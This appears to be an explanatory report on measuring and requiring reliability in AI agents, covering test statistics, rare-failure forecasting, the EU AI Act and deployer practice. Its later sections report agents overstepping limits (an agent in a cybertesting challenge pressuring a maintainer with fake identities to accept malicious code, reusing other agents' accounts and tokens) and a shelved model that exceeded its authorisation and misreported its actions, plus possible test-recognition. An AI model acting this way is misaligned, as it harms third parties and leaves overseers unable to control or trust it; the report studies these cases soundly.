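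Running 30,000 refunds through an agent costs little, but a clerk who spent three minutes checking each decision would need 1,500 hours, which is most of a working year. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence from one configuration may not be valid for the next, so the clerk may have to start again when the agent changes. Developers update many models more than once a year.

### Very low failure rates

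Engineers met this problem in aircraft software long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as flight controls, where the target can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system meets this target. A thousand copies running continuously would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli also argued that combining several independently written versions doesn't avoid the problem, because testers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

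Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a system's failure rate should believe after watching it run for t hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. To be 99% sure of the next thousand, the observer first needs 99,000 hours without failure. Anyone who claims more confidence than this needs other evidence, such as a proof about the design or experience with similar systems, and the claim then depends mostly on that evidence.

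The argument is less discouraging for the retailer. It needs to test for an error rate of one in ten thousand refunds, which is much less demanding than one failure in a billion hours, and an agent can process refunds much faster than an aircraft accumulates flying time. But the argument applies in full to a failure that must practically never happen. The problem may be worse for a language model than for flight controls, because engineers can read conventional source code and reason about what it will do.

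### What a thousand variants are worth

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and variants of the same task may not be independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 families of comparable refund tasks with ten variants each, which makes 1,000 tests. If every family passes or fails as a whole, the other nine variants add nothing to the first. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

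design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants in a family and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants in the same family. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would estimate the average equally well. The table shows the consequences for an agent that fails 10% of all tests.

| | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
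| Design effect | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| Independent tests that the 1,000 are worth | 110 | 526 |
| Margin of error on the 90% accuracy | ±5.6 points | ±2.6 points |
| Chance that a variant fails if another in its family passed | 1% | 9% |
| Chance that a variant fails if another in its family failed | 91% | 19% |

The last two rows follow from the definition of the correlation ρ. With an average failure rate p, a variant fails with probability p(1 − ρ) after a pass and p + ρ(1 − p) after a failure.

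Scattered failures thus make the average easier to estimate, because nearly every test adds new information, but they make a single pass very weak evidence about the next variant. One pass lowers the estimated chance of failure on a neighbouring variant from 10% to 9% when ρ is 0.1, and from 10% to 1% when ρ is 0.9.

The correlation can differ widely within one benchmark, as GPT-5's results on IFEval++ show. Its 13 failures with forbidden words were scattered, giving a correlation of about zero, so the 480 tests were as informative as about 480 independent tests. Its 20 failures with word counts came from only six instructions. The correlation there was between 0.24 and 0.65, depending on how the failures were divided among the six, so the 500 tests were only as informative as 73 to 160 independent tests. A single margin of error for the whole benchmark would be about right for forbidden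 words but too narrow for word counts.

### How many passes clear one family

If the retailer plans to let the agent handle lost parcels without supervision, it needs to know the failure rate for lost parcels, not just the average over 100 families. To show at the 95% level that the agent fails less than 1% of the time on a single family, the tester needs 299 straight passes, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Doing this for each of the 100 families takes 29,900 tests.

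Good agents will often fall short of this standard by bad luck. If the true failure rate in every family is 0.1%, each family still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 tests, so about 26 of the 100 will fall short. The tester can run more tests on those families, but that adds to the expense. Families can also pass by luck: of 100 families in which the agent fails exactly 1% of the time, about five will pass.

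Systematic failures take far less testing to detect than erratic ones, provided that the test includes them. If a system passes or fails all the variants in a family of tasks together, testing one or two reveals nearly everything about how it handles that family. But a deficit that affects one request in a thousand will be missing from a random sample of 1,000 requests 37% of the time, leaving the tester with no sign that it exists. Someone who already suspects the deficit can write a test for it in a few minutes.

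### Steady losses and sudden ones

Two agents with the same average failure rate can expose their users to very different losses. Suppose one agent decides a million refunds a year for many retailers and gets 1% wrong, and each error costs $50. If the errors are independent, the expected number of errors is 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100. Losses average $500,000 a year and stay within about $10,000 of that in 95% of years. The retailers can budget for the cost, or an insurer can cover it for a little more than $500,000.

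Now suppose a second agent is perfect in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year a shared fault makes every decision wrong. Its average loss is also $500,000 a year, but it comes as a single loss of $50 million. An insurer that charged the same premium would need reserves a hundred times as large. The insurer could spread the risk by covering many agents, but this would fail if they were all built on the same model.

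Most real systems probably lie between these extremes, and because of the design effect, even a small correlation matters when a system has many users. If errors on any two refunds have a correlation of just 0.001, the standard deviation of the number of errors in a million refunds rises from about 100 to about 3,150, or $157,000. The standard deviation stays at about 31% of the expected loss however many retailers join, whereas with independent errors that percentage would shrink towards zero.

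Waymo's school-bus fault was shared in this sense, because one software release put it into more than 3,000 cars. Pan and colleagues report that failures recorded in the field can be dependent and "overdispersed", meaning their counts vary more than they would if the failures were independent. They recommend widening the estimated uncertainty to match and modelling how one failure may trigger another.

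Shared failures are at least easier to notice. If an agent suddenly refuses every refund, hundreds of customers will complain the same morning, and the retailer will switch it off. But if it wrongly refuses one customer in a hundred, each of them may assume the decision was correct. Independent errors are easy to insure only if the cost of each is limited. An agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting a company's records on each task doesn't produce a steady loss for that company, even if its failures are independent.

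### When the test differs from the job

The analysis so far applies when the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks in use. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models what happens when they aren't, since each organisation's mix of tasks differs from a public benchmark's. His central result is that losses in use exceed those on the benchmark exactly when an organisation most often gives the system the tasks it handles worst.

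The organisation's loss and the benchmark's loss are weighted averages of the same error rates. For each type of task, the difference in weight is its share of the organisation's tasks minus its share of the benchmark's. Multiplying each difference by the error rate for that type and adding the results gives the difference between the two losses. In a made-up example, two shops buy the same agent because a benchmark shows a 10% error rate.

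| Type of refund | Error rate | Share in the benchmark | Share at a local shop | Share at an exporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened goods | 2% | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Damaged goods | 10% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Foreign currency | 30% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | | 10% | 4.6% | 15.6% |

The local shop does better than the benchmark and the exporter does worse, with the same agent. In the bridge example from Gans's earlier model, the user always did worse than the average suggested. Here a user can do better or worse, and anyone who knows the error rates and the mix can calculate the difference in advance.

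According to Gans, the same mechanism governs when to roll a system out, whether to audit one's own tasks first, where to spend money on reliability and when to check outputs afterwards. In the example, eliminating foreign-currency errors would cut the exporter's error rate by 12 points and the local shop's by 1.5. The benchmark would show a 6-point improvement, which is wrong for both. Gans therefore wants providers to report performance by category, so that each organisation can reweight it.

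That seems good advice for systematic deficits, but reweighting makes no difference for an agent like B, whose error rate is the same for any mix of refunds. Reporting by category also means that each estimate rests on fewer tests. If a provider divides 1,000 tests equally among 20 categories, each has only 50, and even a category with no failures could have a true failure rate of almost 6%.

Use can also differ from a test in ways other than the task mix. For example, real customers may write in ways that no test included. The Stanford team whose work CSET describes warned that training changes that improve a system's measured qualities might not affect unmeasured ones, including its real-world performance.

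### Forecasting failures that a test did not produce

The only fact the rule of three uses about each trial is whether it failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each trial by estimating how close it came to failing. They point out that developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

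Their starting point is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a particular unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times may comply on the hundredth attempt, so the elicitation probability can be above zero even if the first test went well. Jones and colleagues forecast the largest such probability among the many queries a model will receive:

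1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular answer.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

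The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in a thousand has at least 0.001. In base ten, −log p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases take it to 2.25 and then about 1.69, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 0.006, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.02.

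The line is based on a theory about the extreme values of large samples, and using it means assuming that the tail has a particular shape. That assumption lets the method go further than the rule of three, which doesn't need it but can only show that the failure rate is below 0.3% after 1,000 queries without a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Using two older Claude models and their versions from before safety training, they made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72%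 for the simpler method. A developer who underestimates the risk may release an unsafe model.

Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble but rather rough for certifying that a model is safe. A forecast of 1 in 100,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and about one forecast in seven was off by more than a factor of ten.

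The forecasts were closer in a more realistic trial. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a revealing keyword. Their predictions of whether any query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time. In another trial, on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. The average error was 0.14 for questions on which no test prompt had made the model choose the bad action more than half the time.

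They also estimated the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment is harmful. That chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

Jones and colleagues identify two main limits. First, the queries used to make the forecast and those used to check it came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach and users find new uses. Second, the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, so extrapolation to billions of queries is untested. Sampling each query hundreds of times also takes a lot of computation when one trial is an agent working for hours.

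### Why a failed attempt proves little about danger

Safety evaluators often want to show that a model can't do something, such as break into a computer network. Erratic performance makes this hard, because one success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the run went badly. If a model succeeds in 20% of runs, all five of five attempts will fail 33% of the time. After five failures in five attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 45%.

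The relevant metric also changes from pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, to pass@k, the chance that at least one does. The retailer needs every refund to be right, but an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds in 20% of runs is far too unreliable for the retailer to use, yet it gives an attacker who makes ten attempts an 89% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also usually tell which attempt worked, while the retailer has no perfect way to check whether a refund is right.

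This reasoning can overstate the danger. Attempts cost money, and a failed one may alert the defenders. An attack with many steps may also need every step to succeed, in which case unreliability hinders the model just as it does in ordinary clerical work.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs its harder hacking challenges five times per model and averages the results. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Averaging over many challenges gives a fair estimate of a model's general skill, but five runs give only a rough estimate of its success rate on any one challenge. An evaluator who made only one attempt would sometimes record a failure on a task the model could usually do.

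### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI's testing produced an unusually well-documented example of a rare and serious failure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, allowing Internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

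An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live Internet, in 10 of the runs. It found no resulting real-world harm.

Ten in 122 is 8.2%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14% if the runs are treated as independent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which allows a breakdown by model.

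| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14% |

The overall figure depends on how often AISI ran each model. If the seven models were weighted equally, the average would be 3.4%. Gans describes the same effect for types of task. The zero rate for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each.

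The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, so Sol's single bad run might have gone differently if the other agent had never run.

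All 122 runs also used variants of a single type of challenge, so they cover only one of the types needed to estimate how often agents misbehave on hacking challenges in general. If results within a type have a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 13.1, and the 122 runs give about as much information about that general rate as nine runs, each on a different type of challenge.

The test conditions were also unusual. AISI notes that the public can't get these models in the configurations it tested, and that nobody had told the agents how they could use the Internet. Mistakes in the instructions for some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 received such instructions in ten runs and tried the forbidden route in seven. These mistakes can't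 explain all the unsanctioned actions, because AISI also found some in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

For ordinary use, 8.2% is therefore probably much too high. Anthropic had earlier searched its own records for incidents of this kind. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of Internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Four in 9.2 million is less than one in two million, but that figure is also hard to interpret, because most of those runs may have given the model no reason to attack anything. Pan and colleagues warn that a count of failures isn't a rate unless somebody has recorded the exposure, such as hours of work or tool calls. For these incidents, the most useful measure of exposure would be the number of times an agent was stuck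 and could reach a real target.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later restarted the most serious run many times from one point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Jones and colleagues call this kind of rate an elicitation probability, and 83% is very high. Mythos 5's attack was rare across the 122 runs mainly because few runs reached that situation. The model behaved quite predictably in that situation, so part of what looked erratic was a systematic deficit. Testers could look for such a deficit by setting up similar situations.

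Replays from a single point don't show how Mythos 5 behaves in other difficult situations. Newer models misbehaved much less in follow-up tests by Anthropic and AISI, according to XenoSpectrum. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. If that is why, more runs would give a more precise estimate of how often the models misbehave in tests, but not in real use. AISI (2026) argues in its follow-up that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

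## How much reliability is required before deployment?

Testing can put an upper bound on an agent's failure rate, but somebody still has to decide how low that bound must be. The answer depends on the job, because a wrong refund does less harm than a wrong diagnosis. Mistakes also do less harm when a colleague corrects them before they take effect.

### Weighing a single case

A company can start by comparing what it gains from handing a case to the agent with what it expects to lose:

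use the agent if b > e × L + c

Here b is the benefit per case, e is the share of cases in which an error takes effect, L is the average cost of such an error, and c is the cost of checking a case.

Suppose the retailer sells expensive appliances, and each wrong refund decision costs it $400. Agent B still gets 10% of refunds wrong. Without B, a clerk would decide each refund at a cost of $8, so b is $8.

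If B works as an assistant, it proposes a decision and a reviewer checks it. Suppose checking and correcting cost an average of $3 per refund, and the reviewer catches nine errors in ten. Errors then take effect in 1% of cases, which adds $4 to the average cost per refund. The total is $7, so the retailer gains an average of $1 per refund. If B works unattended, the retailer pays nothing for checking, but errors cost an average of $40 per refund and the retailer loses $32.

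Solving the rule for the agent's own error rate shows how good it has to be in each role.

| Cost of one mistake | A reviewed assistant is worth using below | Dropping the review is worthwhile below |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 3.3% |
| $400 | 12.5% | 0.83% |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 0.033% |

If each mistake costs $400, an unattended agent breaks even at an error rate of 2%, but between 0.83% and 2% the retailer makes more money by keeping the reviewer. The strictest figure in the table, 0.033%, is hard to verify. The retailer would need about 9,000 independent refunds without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below that level.

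Whether the reviewed assistant is worth using also depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer misses three errors in ten instead of one, the assistant's cost rises from $7 to $15 per refund, and it is no longer worth using. Agent A needs no reviewer because it fails only on refunds in foreign currency. The retailer can leave those refunds to a clerk and let A decide the other 90% unattended. This saves an average of $7.20 per refund, compared with $1 for B, which is equally accurate.

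The rule uses averages, so it is unsuitable when one error could ruin the company or kill someone. The required reliability also depends on whose losses are included in L. A customer whom B wrongly refuses may lose the price of a refrigerator, while the retailer loses only some goodwill. A retailer that counts only its own losses will accept a lower standard than its customers would, which is a good argument for setting some standards by law.

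### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets standards for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include systems for recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Retail refunds aren't among these uses, so agent B would probably fall outside the rules, but a similar agent that screened job applicants would not.

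Article 15 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

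Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 74* page ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The requirement should therefore become stricter as systems improve, but it may be lenient in fields where even the best systems are erratic.

The meaning of "consistently" is also unclear. A screening system that judges 90% of applicants correctly every month performs consistently in one sense, even if it would reject an application on Monday and accept the same one on Tuesday. The duty to resist inconsistencies seems to fit that problem better, but the provider doesn't have to declare how often such reversals happen.

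Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy. If a screening system failed like agent A, on one recognizable kind of application, its provider would have to disclose that weakness once it knew of it. If the system failed like agent B, the provider would have no such circumstance to describe, and the employer would learn only that the system was 90% accurate, not which applicants it was likely to misjudge.

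None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. The obligations themselves have not changed, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a system's underlying model could therefore bring it under the Act, if that counts as a significant design change.

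### The missing technical standard

Technical standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level" into criteria a company can check. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to draft standards for several areas, including accuracy and robustness. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows a standard gains a presumption of conformity once the Commission has accepted the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. This means authorities presume that the company meets the corresponding legal requirement.

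The Commission listed the first of these standards in October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it covers quality management under Article 17, so following it creates no presumption that a system meets the requirements on accuracy or consistency. The comment period for the draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, ended on 6 January 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. Because that draft belongs to a framework of general requirements for all sectors, it seems unlikely to set a maximum error rate for hiring or credit decisions.

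The high-risk duties were postponed partly because standards were late. But the new dates are fixed, according to Legal 500, so the duties will begin even if the remaining standards aren't ready. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on any draft that receives a positive response at the enquiry stage, and to leave any comments for the next version. They call this measure exceptional and temporary. The process has also been criticised for a lack of openness, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

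### Numerical limits in aviation and industry

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical threshold for reliability. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before deployment, to document where the results may not generalise, and to monitor the system in use. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI advises against extrapolating a system's performance from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal tests.

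Aviation and industrial control have explicit reliability targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets them for large aircraft according to how severe a failure's effects would be. The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for equipment such as an emergency shutdown valve. For equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, each level is a range for the probability that the equipment fails dangerously when needed.

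| Rule | What it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Catastrophic failure, such as loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Aviation | Hazardous failure | About 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Aviation | Major failure | About 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | The most critical safety functions | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands |
| IEC 61508, level 1 | The least critical safety functions | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands |
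| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | No number |
| NIST framework | Any AI system | No number |

Rabanser and colleagues also cite these fields as models for AI. They say level 4 requires a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but that is the strict end of the range for that level. Agent B, which fails on one refund in ten, would just miss even level 1 if deciding refunds were a safety function.

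The contrast with AI is smaller than it appears in the table, because neither field establishes these rates by testing software alone. Engineers can use records of similar parts to calculate how often a valve or sensor will fail, but they have no such records for a new program. For aircraft software they follow a standard, DO-178C, which requires more thorough development and verification when a fault could do more harm. Meeting that standard doesn't justify claiming a particular failure rate for the program.

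AI therefore lacks both a numerical reliability limit and a way to show that a model meets one. Aircraft engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and test those lines. A language model has no lines of code that implement a rule such as "refuse refunds after 30 days". If a regulator copied a limit of one failure in a billion, nobody could show that a model met it, and there is no agreed way of building models that could substitute for that proof.

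### Thresholds that rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot, where it can do no damage, to real use. They compare this with certifying an aircraft before it enters service. The requirements would vary with the job. A customer-service agent might need minimum scores for consistency and predictability, and an agent that writes code might face stricter rules about destructive operations such as deleting files. They also want organisations to report incidents and investigate their causes, as airlines do.

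Rabanser and colleagues don't propose figures for how much reliability is required before deployment, and it would be hard to choose good ones for all agents at once. An organisation that sets a minimum for consistency also needs one for accuracy, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers may improve the scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that companies may treat a passing score as sufficient when it is only necessary. They also recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals, since databases and tools change.

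They also recommend requiring more reliability as autonomy increases. The refund example shows how steep the increase can be, since B needs an error rate below 12.5% to be useful under review and below 0.83% before the retailer should drop the reviewer. This helps explain why coding assistants became popular while they still made many mistakes.

The EU treats human involvement differently. Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, having a person in the process doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and high-risk systems must then have human oversight. This is a sensible safeguard against companies adding a nominal reviewer to avoid the law. But it also puts a system that drafts credit decisions in the same class as one that makes them, although the second needs to be far more reliable.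 The standards could still distinguish the two under the "appropriate level" requirement in Article 15.

### What deployers do

Many companies have deployed agents without waiting for such standards. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) examines how they do it, using interviews with 20 teams and survey responses from 306 people who build agents, all collected between April and November 2025. It focuses on the 86 systems in the survey that were in production or in a pilot with real users.

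Most of these companies had limited what the agent could do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Short runs leave less room for errors to build up. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes ten in a row about 90% of the time.

Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the main steps in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated copy of the system, with strict automated checks before any change took effect.

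Other teams limited the damage an agent could do. One agent that investigates faults in computer systems could read the live system and write a report, but only an engineer could change anything. Some agents had the same access rights as the employee using them. About half of the surveyed systems served a company's own staff, who can spot mistakes more easily than customers and suffer less from them.

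People also did much of the checking. In the survey, 74% of systems relied on human evaluation, and 52% used another language model as a judge. All the interviewed teams that used such a judge combined it with human review. Some sent experts the answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of those with high scores.

When asked for their top development priority, 38% of respondents chose the group of problems that includes reliability, robustness and scaling, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Interviews with 20 teams revealed some of the reasons reliability is hard to achieve. Fifteen had no formal benchmark, and teams that needed one sometimes spent months collecting and labelling examples. Feedback can also be slow, since an AI insurance agent's mistake may be noticed only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is late. New models can break instructions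 that worked with the old ones, so some teams keep old models running alongside the new.

These results describe how companies cope with unreliable agents, but Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues didn't measure how often the agents failed. None of the 86 systems came from teams that had given up on agents, and the respondents came largely from the researchers' own professional circles. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation. The agents used 2025 models, so companies may let agents run longer now.

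Users report similar problems. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had a version of its Claude model interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week of December 2025. Unreliability was the most common worry, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). People named 2.3 worries on average, so unreliability wasn't necessarily the main one for everyone who mentioned it. Worry about jobs was a better predictor of how people felt about AI overall than worry about unreliability.

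The category is broader than inconsistency, because it includes invented facts, false citations and the burden of checking. In a separate part of the analysis, 37% of people described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of them had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it, but they also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. One American complained of a permanent "fact-check tax", which is the checking cost c in the decision rule.

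Everyone interviewed was an active user, so the study probably missed people who had given up on Claude because of its mistakes. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. The study is therefore better evidence that unreliability is a common nuisance, even for people who find AI useful, than of exactly how common it is.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also have to decide how reliable a model must be before they release it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She said it had also fallen short in how it told users about the work it had done.

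The new model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report. But compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model it was meant to follow, it was less honest about which actions it had taken and worse about asking the user's permission before going ahead with tasks. In some cases it tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

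Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. This suggests one way greater capability can reduce reliability, because the persistence that helps an agent finish a task also helps it get past deliberate restrictions. False reports make the problem worse for unattended agents, since a company that relies mainly on an agent's own account of its work may not find out that the agent broke a rule.

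The decision shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a more capable model because it is less dependable. Other developers can learn little from it about how much reliability to require, because these accounts include neither the model's failure rates nor the level OpenAI would have accepted. OpenAI gave no new release date for the model, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

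### People are inconsistent too

A strict reliability requirement for AI may be unfair if the people it would replace couldn't meet it. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 examiners were given pairs of fingerprints that they had already compared about seven months earlier. They reached the same conclusion on 90.0% of the pairs from the same finger and 85.9% of the pairs from different fingers. Experts in other fields can be less consistent. When Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) asked seven experienced software professionals to estimate the work in the same task twice, the two estimates differed by 71% on average.

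By comparison, two runs of the same agent in the Princeton tests would agree on success or failure roughly 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the agent. The tasks differ too much to rank human experts against agents, but the figures show that many human experts would fail a requirement of perfect consistency.

Human error also changes the decision rule, which so far assumed that clerks are always right. If clerks get a share h of the appliance refunds wrong, using the agent saves $8 plus h × $400 in avoided losses per refund. If h is above 8%, even the unattended agent B would be better than the clerks, and a retailer that rejected B for its 10% error rate would be keeping the worse option.

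The argument is sound, but it supports using B more strongly than it supports leaving B unattended. If the reviewer still catches nine errors in ten, B costs $7 per refund with review and $40 without it, however bad the clerks are. The argument also requires a measured value of h. Only 39% of the teams surveyed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues compared their agents with existing software or with people doing the job, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

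People's inconsistency can also be easier to manage. When the fingerprint examiners changed a definite answer, they usually changed it to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite answer. They were less consistent on pairs they rated as difficult, so a laboratory could use those ratings to decide which comparisons need a second examiner. The most accurate agent in the Princeton tests gave almost no such warning. A fault in one model also affects every company that uses it, whereas different clerks tend to have different bad habits.

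### Delay, variety and cheap checks

Waiting for a better system also means going without the benefits of the current one. If the retailer handles 10,000 appliance refunds a month and gains $1 on each by using a reviewed agent, waiting six months costs it $60,000. The loss can be much larger where the alternative is no help at all. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found companies using agents for work they were short of staff to do, and one of Anthropic's interviewees credited Claude with helping to find the right diagnosis after nine years of misdiagnosis.

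These are good reasons to start early, but the retailer can save money now by using B with a reviewer instead of unattended. The reviewer's corrections will also show when the error rate approaches 0.83%, which is much of the evidence the retailer needs to stop reviewing. This works less well where nobody is available to review, which is often where the need is greatest. A company without reviewers could at least begin with tasks whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

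In creative work, people may want variation that would be a fault in other tasks. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but do its job badly. Training a model to be more consistent may also discourage it from exploring, which is how it finds new solutions. They recommend that users leave out any reliability measure that conflicts with their purpose.

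Variety is welcome in the content of creative work, but the work should still meet the request every time. An advertiser who asks for ten slogans of at most eight words wants ten different slogans, all within that limit. A test for creative work can therefore still measure how consistently a system meets the request.

Cheap checking can make an unreliable agent useful. Suppose a mistake costs $400, and an automatic test costs 10 cents and catches 99% of errors. An agent that was wrong half the time would then cost $2.10 per case in checks and undetected errors, far less than the $8 it saves, although it would need extra attempts. Programming comes closest to this, because an agent can compile its code and run the tests within minutes.

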